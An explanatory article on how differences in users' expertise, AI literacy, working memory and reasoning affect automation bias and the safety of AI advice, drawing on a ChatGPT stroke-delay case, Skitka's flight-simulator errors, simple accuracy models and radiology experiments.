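# How differences in users' knowledge, training and reasoning affect the safety of AI advice

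## How users differ and why it matters for safety

AI advice is a software-generated recommendation, prediction or answer that a person may accept, change or reject before acting. A radiologist sees a suggested category next to a mammogram, a recruiter gets a ranked list of applicants, and a patient types a symptom into a chatbot and reads the reply. Because a person decides whether to act on the advice, the harm from a wrong recommendation depends partly on who receives it. People differ in what they know, what their work has trained them to do, how much they can keep in mind and how they reason. Research on how people go wrong with automated aids developed around aviation and health care long before chatbots, and much of its vocabulary still applies.

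### One reply, three readers

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had bouts of double vision after a catheter procedure for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain. His heart specialist called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, he already suspected a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He asked ChatGPT (model 3.5) whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. It said yes and listed medication, blood pressure changes and nerve stimulation as causes, but not stroke. It also told him to inform his doctor and said that such disturbances mostly pass. He stayed at home for about another 24 hours,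 until a third episode made him call an ambulance. The hospital's working diagnosis was acute stroke, later changed to a transient ischemic attack, a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that often precedes a stroke. When Saenger and colleagues asked the chatbot directly whether the symptom could be a stroke, it said this was possible and urged him not to delay.

Suppose a patient, a junior doctor and a stroke neurologist all read that first reply. The patient can catch the error without knowing any medicine, either by noticing that his question left out the thing he feared or by acting on the line about informing his doctor. The junior doctor learned in training that sudden double vision in someone with atrial fibrillation may come from a clot, but she may not think of it at the end of a night shift, with a plausible list of benign causes on the screen. The neurologist would ask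 about stroke first and see the gap at once.

The specialist has to be the right one, though. The heart specialist in the real case had good reason to think of clots and reassured the patient anyway. General practitioners also miss these attacks when no software is involved. *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke*, an interview study, includes a doctor who sent a patient with visual symptoms to an eye clinic, unaware that the patient had had such an attack before. "Caused by ChatGPT" is therefore somewhat stronger than the story supports, because a doctor had already reassured the man and he did not follow an instruction to seek help.

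### What varies from user to user

Domain expertise is knowledge and skill in the task itself, such as reading mammograms. It lets users compare the AI's advice with their own answer. The most direct measure of it is unaided accuracy, the share of cases a person gets right without AI advice. Domain expertise takes years to build and covers a narrow range of tasks. People can also lose it after a period of relying on automated help, which is called deskilling.

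Researchers often use time in practice as a stand-in for skill because it is easy to record, but the two can differ. A doctor with twenty years' experience may have read very few mammograms. *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) compared experts, who were physicians and paediatricians, with novices, who were medical students, on forearm fractures in children. That split sorts people by career stage at least as much as by skill with fractures.

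AI literacy means knowing what an AI system can do, how it fails and how to check its output. People can pick up the basics in days, and the knowledge dates quickly, since the next model may fail in other places. It does not come bundled with domain expertise. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, which tested 57 computer science students, those with more security expertise agreed more with the recommendations they saw, while expertise in machine learning made no difference. (Agreement is not correctness, so the result separates the two kinds of knowledge without showing which one protects.)

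Users also differ in how readily they recall what they have learned, which fades with disuse and improves with practice. A person may have learned about a drug interaction but not think of it when it matters, and so not look it up. This is one reason to take seriously the position of *The extended hollowed mind* that foundational knowledge remains indispensable even to people who can ask an AI system for any fact.

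Working memory is the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds while doing a task. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, puts it at about four chunks, each being whatever the person handles as a single item. Experts fit more into each chunk. A neurologist may hold "clot after ablation" as one item, while a student must hold the procedure, the heart rhythm, the drug and the symptom separately. Capacity is fairly steady in a healthy adult, but interruptions and other tasks use it up, leaving less for checking advice. Sánchez adds that vigilance falls with fatigue and heavy caseloads, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* lists overload, complexity and fatigue as conditions that worsen complacency towards automation.

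Reasoning habits include anchoring, where a first number or idea skews later judgment towards it, and premature closure, where a doctor stops looking once one diagnosis fits. Another is base-rate neglect, where someone judges a case by its appearance and ignores how common the condition is. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how base-rate neglect may interact with a bias in the AI system. According to Sánchez, programmes aimed only at removing biases have had inconsistent benefit, and gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biases do. Telling users to slow down and think will not help those who lack the necessary knowledge.

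Users' confidence in their own ability is separate from the ability itself. Calibration is how closely a person's or system's confidence matches how often they are right. Poor calibration can cause harm in either direction, since an overconfident user may dismiss a correct warning and an underconfident user may abandon a correct answer. Confidence can change from one case to the next, and it seems to affect some steps in using advice more than others. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's overall confidence in themselves and in the system was associated with whether they asked for advice but not with whether they followed it, though participants received advice on only two trials.

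A licence or course certificate covers only traits that change slowly. It does not cover fatigue, which may make a radiologist less likely to catch an AI's mistake on the last film of a long shift than on the first.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it enough, even when other available information contradicts it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s, in research on cockpit automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the formal definition, which describes the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

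In *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result. People commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. They commit an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The man with double vision came closer to an error of omission. He failed to act because a danger was missing from a list, not because the reply told him to stay at home.

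Skitka's experiment shows why the distinction matters. Eighty undergraduates monitored gauges and a map during simulated flights. Half had an automated aid that prompted them when they needed to respond. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aided students handled about 89 of 100 events correctly, compared with 84 for the others. But on the six events where the aid gave no prompt, the aided students missed an average of 2.44, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six false directives.

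A false directive gives users a claim they can reject if they know enough and are willing to overrule the system. When the system fails to raise an alert, users must already be searching to notice the problem, which depends more on attention and spare working memory than on willingness to overrule the system. Sánchez suggests that a missing alert may matter as much as an incorrect one.

The philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. The bias is weak when users act on a system's cues, or on the absence of cues, without consulting easily available contrary evidence, and strong when they know of that evidence and follow the system anyway. More time might prevent much of the weak kind, but it is less clear how it would help users who already know of the contrary evidence. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*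 found automation bias in both naive and expert participants.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and how to count them

Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, which is also a safety problem because a doctor who dismisses a correct warning can lose a patient. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish all three from trust, which is an attitude. A person can trust a system but seldom use it, or distrust it but have to use it. Raees and Papangelis also point out that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will score well but is only complying, not relying on it appropriately.

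Researchers measure over-reliance in two main ways, and the choice affects any comparison between experts and novices. The first uses only the advice and the final answer, while the second also uses what the user thought before seeing the advice.

| User's first answer | AI advice | Final answer | Counted by final answer | Counted by first and final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
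| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |

Counting over-reliance by final answers alone can include mistakes that users would have made without the advice. Suppose a novice gets 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions right unaided and an expert gets 90% right. They then see AI advice that is always wrong, and neither changes an answer. By this count, the novice over-relies on 40% of the questions and the expert on 10%, although neither took any advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises a similar objection to measures of simple agreement, which don't separate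 people who followed the AI system from people who already thought the same. Asking users for an answer before showing them the advice solves this problem, but many users outside the laboratory see the advice before they have formed a view.

### Why variation is a hazard in itself

A trial of an advice system measures the combined performance of the software and its users. Suppose the software is wrong in 10 cases out of 100. If specialists catch eight of those errors and novices catch only three, two errors get past the specialists and seven get past the novices. A safety figure from a trial with specialists would therefore mislead anyone who sold the software to novices. General-purpose chatbots have no fixed user group. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice.

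Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance in their review used lay people or crowd workers, and many gave them tasks unrelated to what they knew. Hospitals should therefore be cautious about applying the results to their own staff.

An average gain can hide harm to some users and in some types of case. If eight readers in a department of ten gain five percentage points of accuracy from an AI system and two lose ten points, the department gains two points on average, and a trial that reports only the average will make the system look like a success. The two who got worse may be the junior readers who cover nights. Similarly, Skitka's aided students did better overall but far worse when the aid gave no prompt. Whether advice helps or harms a given user depends on how often the user and the AI are each right and on how well the user can tell which one is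 right. The users whom wrong advice hurts most are often those with the most to gain from right advice, so it would be a mistake to conclude that novices should go without it.

How much protection a human check provides depends on who is checking and under what conditions. *From model failure to system harm* cites recent oversight research arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without knowledge, mental capacity, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. Knowledge and mental capacity vary between users and from hour to hour. Authority and opportunity depend on the workplace, so even an expert nurse who spots a wrong dose is not a safeguard if they cannot stop the order. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats over-reliance as a partial loss of the user's control over the system. Adding a second checker does not reliably fix this.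 *Check the box!* describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

### Which fields supply the evidence

Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine, partly because health care, like aviation, came to depend on automated tools early. Medicine also suits the question unusually well because doctors come in graded ranks, from student to consultant, and a biopsy or a later scan often settles who was right. Hiring decisions lack such a check, but *Check the box!* studied automation bias in personnel selection, and *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* looked at teachers who read a percentage score for suspected AI text before judging an essay. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, name law and public administration alongside health care as fields where the bias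 has become a serious challenge. Experiments with lay people draw on a wider mix of tasks, and education, business and leisure were prominent among the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

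## Theory of how users catch or miss wrong advice

To catch an error in AI advice, a user usually has to form a view of the case, notice that the advice conflicts with it, recall the knowledge needed to judge between them, check the facts and overrule the system. Users differ at each step, and failing at one can be enough to make a user accept the wrong advice.

### From first view to override

Whether users can form their own view of the right answer depends mostly on domain expertise. A pharmacist who expects a low dose for a patient with weak kidneys can compare the AI's figure with that expectation, while someone with no expectation can only judge whether the figure looks plausible. A user who reads the advice before forming a view may also anchor on it.

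Noticing a conflict takes attention and spare working memory, and it also depends on how easy the case is for the user. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, cite earlier findings that people notice an aid's mistakes more on easy tasks than on difficult ones. A case that is easy for an expert may be hard for a novice, so the novice may miss a mistake that the expert would notice.

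The user then needs relevant knowledge at the right moment. Some of this knowledge is about the task, such as which drugs interact, and some is AI literacy, such as knowing that a chatbot can invent a reference. Checking the advice takes time, a trustworthy source and enough background to understand it.

Overriding advice requires the authority to act and depends on the user's confidence. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to disregard automated advice when their self-confidence exceeds their trust in the system, particularly in familiar settings. Disregarding the advice protects them only when their own judgment is correct.

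Small failure rates compound over several steps. A user who starts with the right answer and completes each of the four remaining steps 90% of the time will catch only about 66% of errors. But users don't always follow this sequence. A surgeon who ignores the AI's advice keeps a right answer without checking anything, and a patient with no view of his own can still catch an error by looking up the claim.

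### A simple model of gains and losses

Four numbers are enough for a rough account of what advice does to a user's accuracy:

- *a* is the AI's accuracy.
- *h* is the user's unaided accuracy.
- *c* is the chance that a user who is wrong adopts right advice.
- *w* is the chance that a user who is right switches to wrong advice.

The change in the user's accuracy is then

a(1 − h)c − (1 − a)hw

The first term is the share of cases in which right advice corrects a user who was wrong, and the term subtracted from it is the share in which wrong advice misleads a user who was right. If a user always defers, c and w both equal 1, so the formula reduces to a − h and the user ends up exactly as accurate as the AI.

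The model assumes that the user is equally accurate on the cases the AI gets right and the cases it gets wrong. It also assumes that right advice never makes the user less accurate and that wrong advice never makes the user more accurate.

In an invented example, a novice has h = 0.60, c = 0.8 and w = 0.7, and an expert has h = 0.85, c = 0.5 and w = 0.3. The novice follows most advice, while the expert is less likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong.

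| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 90% of the time | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| The same, only on cases the AI gets right | 92% | 92.5% |
| The same, only on cases the AI gets wrong | 18% | 59.5% |
| Accuracy with an AI that is right 60% of the time | 62.4% | 79.3% |

With the better AI, the novice's average accuracy rises by almost 25 percentage points and nearly matches the expert's. But on the cases the AI gets wrong, the novice's accuracy falls from 60% to 18%, while the expert's falls from 85% to about 60%. The two perform almost equally when the AI is right, so nearly all of the remaining gap comes from the one case in ten where it is wrong. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might replace the expert with a novice using this system, and would then lose most of its protection against the system's mistakes.

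With the weaker AI, the novice gains about 2 points and the expert loses about 6. The novice benefits from any AI that is right more than about 57% of the time, but the expert needs one that is right more than about 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that automation with reliability below 70–75% can leave people worse off than no automation. But no single threshold seems to apply to everyone. In the model, an AI that is right 70% of the time would help this novice and harm this expert.

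Average accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad. Over 1,000 cases, the better AI corrects about 68 of the expert's errors and causes about 26 new ones. It might mostly correct small misgradings but occasionally lead her to drop a correct cancer diagnosis. If the average error it causes does more than about 2.6 times the harm of the average error it corrects, her patients are worse off even though her accuracy has risen. For the novice, that threshold is nearly 7 times, because he had many more errors to correct.

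Both users are less accurate on average than the AI alone, which would be right 90% of the time. This does not justify removing the expert, who still gets the right answer in six of every ten cases where the AI is wrong. Whether catching those errors makes up for the correct advice she rejects depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

The assumption most likely to fail is that users are equally accurate on cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. A blurred scan, for example, is hard for both the user and the AI. Suppose the expert still gets 85% of all cases right unaided, but only 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong. If w stays at 0.3, her aided accuracy on those cases is 42%, compared with about 60% if the assumption held. A safety case that multiplies the AI's error rate by the expert's average miss rate will then underestimate how often errors get through.

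The other two assumptions are safer, at least for yes-no questions. In an experiment described below, 98.1% of changes in belief were either zero or towards the AI's recommendation, so advice seldom pushed people the opposite way. With more than two possible answers, a wrong suggestion can sometimes help by prompting the user to look again and find the right answer.

### Updating a belief on advice

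The model takes c and w as given. Bayesian updating, the standard account of how to revise a belief on new evidence, gives a way to work out what they should be. A user starts with some odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by how many times more likely the AI would be to give its advice if the claim were true than if it were false.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of people who have it and 1% of people who don't. A flag from either raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 6.5%, and flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

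The second figure holds only if the doctor and the AI make unrelated mistakes. If the AI reads the same X-ray, reacts to the same shadow and flags exactly the patients the doctor flags, its flag adds no information and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treated the flag as independent confirmation would wrongly put the probability at 83%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues model how much damage it does. They measure the quality of information by its precision, which is higher when estimates cluster more tightly around the truth. Let *p* be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, *q* the precision of the user's own evidence and *r* the precision of the AI's. Let *s* be the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. The average squared error of a user working alone is 1/(p + q). For a user who sees the AI's estimate and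 ignores the overlap, it is

1/T + 2sr/T², where T = p + q + r

A user who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse, on average, for seeing the advice, because she could discount any part that repeated what she already knew. If she ignores this overlap, she does worse on average when s is above one half and r is below (2s − 1)(p + q), which happens when the AI is weak and mostly repeats what she knows.

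This can make the same AI helpful to a novice and harmful to an expert. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that p = 1 and r = 1.5. A novice with q = 1 already has 40% of the AI's evidence, and his average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.38. An expert with q = 3 already has 80% of it, and her error rises slightly, from 0.25 to 0.26, because she counts good evidence twice. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss rather than what they already know.

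They also conclude from the model that if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting the overlap, the AI alone will eventually outperform the person it assists. The model assumes that users know exactly how accurate they and the AI are and get only the overlap wrong, but most people who consult a chatbot know neither their own accuracy nor the AI's.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied people in a position closer to that one. (A DGP is a data-generating process, here whatever produces the AI's recommendations.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI assistant based on a machine-learning model then displayed "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate. About half knew how accurate the AI was, and the rest had no information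 about this.

Under Bayes' rule, advice of a fixed strength should change people's beliefs most when they are unsure and least when they are nearly certain. Participants instead changed their beliefs more when the AI contradicted a firm belief than when they had been unsure, and hardly at all when it confirmed a firm belief. This pattern held in both groups and among participants of higher and lower ability. Radiologists in an earlier experiment also departed from Bayes' rule, by giving AI advice too little weight.

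A user who is confident and right may lose a lot of confidence after wrong advice, but this may be less dangerous than it sounds, for two reasons. First, someone who drops from 95% to 70% confidence would still give the same answer. Second, people who guess ages from photographs are often overconfident, and when they are, a large drop in confidence after a contradiction may be sensible. That would be much less sensible for a well-calibrated specialist.

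### The work of checking

Verification complexity is how much mental work it takes to check whether advice is right. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) used it to challenge the prevailing view in human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once. They reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found the bias in single tasks too, typically diagnostic tasks whose answers were hard to verify. The evidence was uneven, and few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

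The idea helps to explain why users differ, because checking takes some users more work than others. A pharmacist can verify a dose at a glance, while a patient has to find a reliable source, understand it and know that kidney function matters. Even if both are equally willing to check, the patient is more likely to stop early.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) tested whether more complex tasks lead to more automation bias. In the experiment, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of study prescribed drugs for fictional patients in a simulated system. Each patient's list included one drug that could seriously harm them. The system's alerts were correct, incorrect or absent. When the alerts were incorrect, the system failed to flag the harmful drug and flagged a safe one instead. Students could look up every drug in a built-in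 reference, and the researchers told them to believe it over the alerts. Simple cases had three drugs, while complex ones had eight and more patient details to compare.

Students checked the reference less when they had alerts, spending 26.6% of their time in it when the alerts were incorrect and 18.2% when they were correct, compared with 34% when they had no alerts. When the system failed to flag the harmful drug, fewer students looked that drug up than when they had no alerts. The alerts seem to have steered students' attention as well as reduced their effort. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which reports the main results, found that incorrect alerts increased errors, but correct alerts reduced them dramatically.

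Automation bias was no worse in complex cases, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Students were about as likely to look up the drug that mattered, although the share of their time they spent reading fell from 33.6% in simple cases to 19.5% in complex ones. In a separate analysis, students who missed harmful drugs had experienced lower mental load than those who caught them. This counts against the theory that people miss errors because they are overloaded. Perhaps students who skipped checking felt less strain because checking is hard work. If so, users who find an AI system effortless may be at more risk than those who find it tiring.

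Differences between students explained only about 23% of the variation in the share of time they spent in the reference. The situation and chance accounted for the rest. Knowing who tends to check is useful, but a hospital can't use it to predict whether that person will check the next prescription.

### Fast and slow reasoning

Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast kind that takes little effort and a slow kind that draws on working memory. According to these theories, people accept plausible advice by default and examine it only when something prompts them to slow down. A user can therefore miss an error because nothing seemed wrong, because they were too busy to think slowly (on a busy hospital ward, for example), or because they thought the advice through but didn't know enough to spot the error.

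Fast thinking can help users catch wrong advice. A neurologist who immediately thinks of stroke will notice that a reassuring reply looks wrong. Training builds these quick reactions. Novices have fewer of them and must rely on slow reasoning to spot the same errors, so interruptions may impair their judgment more than an expert's.

In one version of the theory, the elaboration likelihood model, people examine a message closely when they are both motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on surface cues such as who sent it. *Check the box!* applied this model to AI tools that preselect job applicants and found that how intensively people checked the tool's output affected the quality of their decisions. With chatbots, fluent writing may act as another surface cue. Sánchez considers it plausible that assured language conveys more confidence than the answer warrants, but found no study that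 tested this directly.

Dual-process accounts are easy to apply after the fact, since one can blame almost any missed error on fast thinking. Testing them requires a separate measure of how much someone deliberated. The prescribing experiment measured the time students spent reading, and the results only partly supported these accounts. Students who missed the harmful drug spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, slightly less than the 28.4% for those who caught it. When the alerts were incorrect, 46% of participants missed the danger despite opening the page that described it. Opening the right page is a deliberate act, so these students had not simply accepted what the screen showed. They either didn't take in the information or didn't recognise that it applied to their patient.

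### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People have good reason to check a system less often when it is nearly always right, because checking takes time and most checks find nothing. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) notes that some theorists call this reduction adaptive, although it lets rare mistakes through. In the experiment, 193 students and other volunteers chose uncrewed vehicles for simulated missions using an aid that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants with the more reliable aid were faster and more accurate overall. Showing more of the aid's working stopped people from rejecting correct advice from the less reliable aid, but not from accepting wrong advice from the more reliable one.

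Even a user who never tires faces a problem of probability. Suppose the expert from the model disagrees with the AI on a yes-no question, and their errors are unrelated. The probability that the AI is the one in error is

(1 − a)h / [(1 − a)h + a(1 − h)]

When the expert disagrees with an AI that is right 60% of the time, she has a 79% chance of being right, so she should usually trust herself. Her chance falls to 39% if the AI is right 90% of the time, and to about 5% if it is right 99% of the time. Deferring to the 99% system is therefore reasonable unless something in the case itself, such as a test result the AI never saw, shows that the AI is wrong. A user who lacks the knowledge to recognise such evidence has no way to pick out the rare error. When errors are rare, users also get little practice in recognising them.

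*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system is generally reliable and they are busy and near the end of a shift. A machine-learning system may still give confident predictions for a patient unlike those in its training data, so the user may get no sign that the case is different.

Errors that are harder to catch don't necessarily do more harm in total. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and the expert relaxes enough that w doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The AI then misleads her exactly as often as before, in about 26 cases per 1,000, although her accuracy on its errors has dropped from about 60% to 34%. If its accuracy rose to 99%, it would mislead her in fewer than 9 cases per 1,000 even if she followed it every time. Overall, the gain in AI accuracy outweighs the loss in human checking. But the checking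 contributes less and less, and anyone who still counts on it in a safety plan will overestimate the protection.

Researchers can also hide this problem by accident. Zhang and colleagues asked 36 students to sort shapes with an automated aid, then excluded four whose accuracy fell below 50% when the more reliable aid was wrong on difficult trials. They took the low accuracy as a sign that the four weren't engaged in the task, and they may have been right. But one would expect the same results from users who had stopped checking a reliable aid, and those users matter most for safety.

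### When many users make the same mistake

When doctors work without AI, one may miss a drug interaction that a colleague would have caught. If both consult the same system and it omits the interaction, they are more likely to both miss it.

Suppose 1,000 experts like the one in the model answer the same question. About 150 would get it wrong without AI, about 75 if they all saw the same right advice, and about 405 if they all saw the same wrong advice. An AI that is right 90% of the time reduces errors overall, but many more of the remaining errors fall on the same questions.

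This weakens second opinions. If three experts work unaided and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong about the same case is about 0.34%. With the 90% AI, each expert becomes more accurate, but the chance that all three are wrong roughly doubles, to 0.70%. Anyone who then takes the experts' agreement as strong evidence commits correlation neglect again, this time about colleagues. For three novices, the chance that all are wrong falls slightly, from 6.4% to 5.6%, because they were so often all wrong without the AI.

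These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast. Doctors who learned from the same textbooks already share some blind spots, so their unaided errors aren't fully independent. Asking doctors for their own views before showing them the advice would preserve more of the variety, provided someone compares those first answers. Shared errors are also easier to trace and correct than scattered ones. Once a hospital finds that a system omits an interaction, it can search its records for every patient affected, and the developer can correct the fault for all users at once.

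## Experiments with professionals of different experience

In the model above, the chance of giving up a right answer for wrong advice (*w*) was 0.7 for the invented novice and 0.3 for the invented expert. Researchers can estimate *w* for real professionals by giving them wrong advice and seeing how many follow it.

Researchers in these experiments start with cases whose right answer they already know, such as old mammograms from women whose later tests showed whether they had cancer. Each case comes with advice, and the researchers make sure some of it is wrong without telling participants which. They then compare people at several career stages, from students to senior specialists. Skitka similarly planted false directives in a flight simulator, but all her participants were undergraduates. Most of the experiments with professionals come from radiology, where "reader" means anyone who interprets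 an image.

Some researchers invent the wrong advice, which lets them choose which errors participants see. Others pick cases that real software got wrong, which is more realistic because software often fails on images that also confuse people. With either method, researchers need each participant's unaided answer to tell whom the advice misled.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category from a simulated AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

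| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups' accuracy differed by no more than three percentage points. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the inexperienced ones. They still got only between five and six of the 12 mammograms right on average, which is a poor result for specialists.

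Average accuracy hides much of this gap, as it did for the invented novice and expert. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced group got about 62% of the 40 mammograms right and the very experienced group about 71%. If only 5% had been wrong and everyone had behaved as they did in the experiment, the averages would have been about 77% and 80%.

These percentages come from different mammograms, some with right advice and others with wrong advice, not from the same mammograms with and without advice. A fall of 60 points is much too large for harder images alone to explain, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly misled many readers. The 26-point gap between the most and least experienced readers is harder to interpret. Very experienced radiologists would probably have done better on those 12 mammograms even without AI, so part of the gap may reflect skill at reading mammograms rather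 than greater resistance to wrong advice.

### Skill at the task and resistance to advice

In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) showed 21 photographs of eardrums to 259 medical students, trainee general practitioners and general practitioners in Sweden between September 2023 and June 2024. Participants had 30 seconds to decide whether each eardrum was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind it without acute infection. Straight afterwards, they saw the same photographs in a new order, with probabilities from an AI system that one of the researchers had made up. The probabilities favoured the right diagnosis on 18 photographs and the wrong one on three.

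Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, and every group improved. On the three photographs with wrong advice, every group got worse.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy before wrong advice | Accuracy after wrong advice | Share of right answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% | about 58% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% | about 55% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% | about 52% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% | about 47% |

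The last column is an estimate of *w*. When the advice was wrong, participants gave up 174 right answers and kept 148, a ratio of about 1.2. Hedman and colleagues report this ratio for each group as an index of automation bias, and the table converts it into the share of right answers given up. For the most experienced doctors the ratio was 0.9, which means they gave up nearly half of their right answers. Their accuracy fell by 20 points, slightly more than the students' did, because they had more right answers to lose. The researchers nevertheless concluded that incorrect suggestions did not mislead these doctors, presumably because the ratio was below 1, but that only shows that they kept more right answers than they gave up.

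Before the advice, the most experienced doctors were 21 points ahead of the students on these photographs. Afterwards they were 19 points ahead, mainly because they knew more about eardrums to begin with. Someone who saw only the final answers might think they were ahead because they had resisted the AI. The doctors seem to have given up a somewhat smaller share of their right answers than the students did, but the estimates rest on about 57 right answers from the doctors and 77 from the students, so the difference could be chance. It is also far smaller than the difference between the invented expert and novice.

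The three photographs were unusually hard. Without advice, participants were right about these 41% of the time, compared with 67% for the others. Someone who is already unsure has better reason to defer to advice, so a system that failed on easy photographs might have misled fewer people.

The comparison is clearer when the groups start at the same level, as they did in an experiment on cerebral aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. For *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) used version 4 of mdbrain, a commercial program that marks possible aneurysms on scans. They chose ten scans on which the program had raised at least one false alarm and ten on which it had correctly marked an aneurysm and raised none. The false alarms were the program's own mistakes, mostly at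 harmless loops and widenings in a vessel.

Nine radiologists read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program's marks and once without. Three were trainees with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were qualified radiologists and three were qualified neuroradiologists. For the places the program wrongly marked as aneurysms, trainees reading without the marks were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of their judgments, radiologists in 60% and neuroradiologists in 63%. With the marks, the figure fell to 23% for the trainees and 47% for the radiologists, though the radiologists' fall could be due to chance. It stayed at 63% for the neuroradiologists.

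Here the difference between the groups does come from how they responded to the advice. The trainees also recommended more follow-up MRI scans for false alarms, 21 with the program and nine without it. They recommended one catheter angiogram, an invasive test, in each condition, so the harm to patients would probably have been mostly extra scans and worry.

The trainees also gained the most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms alone and all of them with the program, while the more experienced groups had little room to improve. A hospital that kept the program from its trainees to spare patients unnecessary scans would probably miss more aneurysms. But each group had only three people, who together made 30 judgments about false alarms, so one unusually trusting trainee could account for much of the shift.

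### False alarms and missed findings

An expert who has seen many harmless loops can recognise one and dismiss a false alarm, but when the program misses an aneurysm, the expert has no mark to judge. Kim and colleagues chose their scans to study false alarms, so their result doesn't show that neuroradiologists are immune to automation bias in general. Many of the participants who read the scans assumed that the program was built to catch nearly everything and showed little concern about what it might miss.

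Experienced mammogram readers do much worse when AI misses a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment published in *Radiology* in July 2026. The test set had 60 mammograms, including 14 AI misses and 14 AI false alarms (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). When the AI failed to flag a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at these mammograms less.

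These readers were experienced. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same experiment, lists ten readers from the UK's National Health Service with a median of 14 years' experience. An editorial on the study, which Hall discusses, observed that they judged the AI's false alarms well but were misled by its misses. This resembles Skitka's distinction between errors of commission and omission. The readers were looking less, and knowing what a harmless shadow looks like helps only when a reader looks at it.

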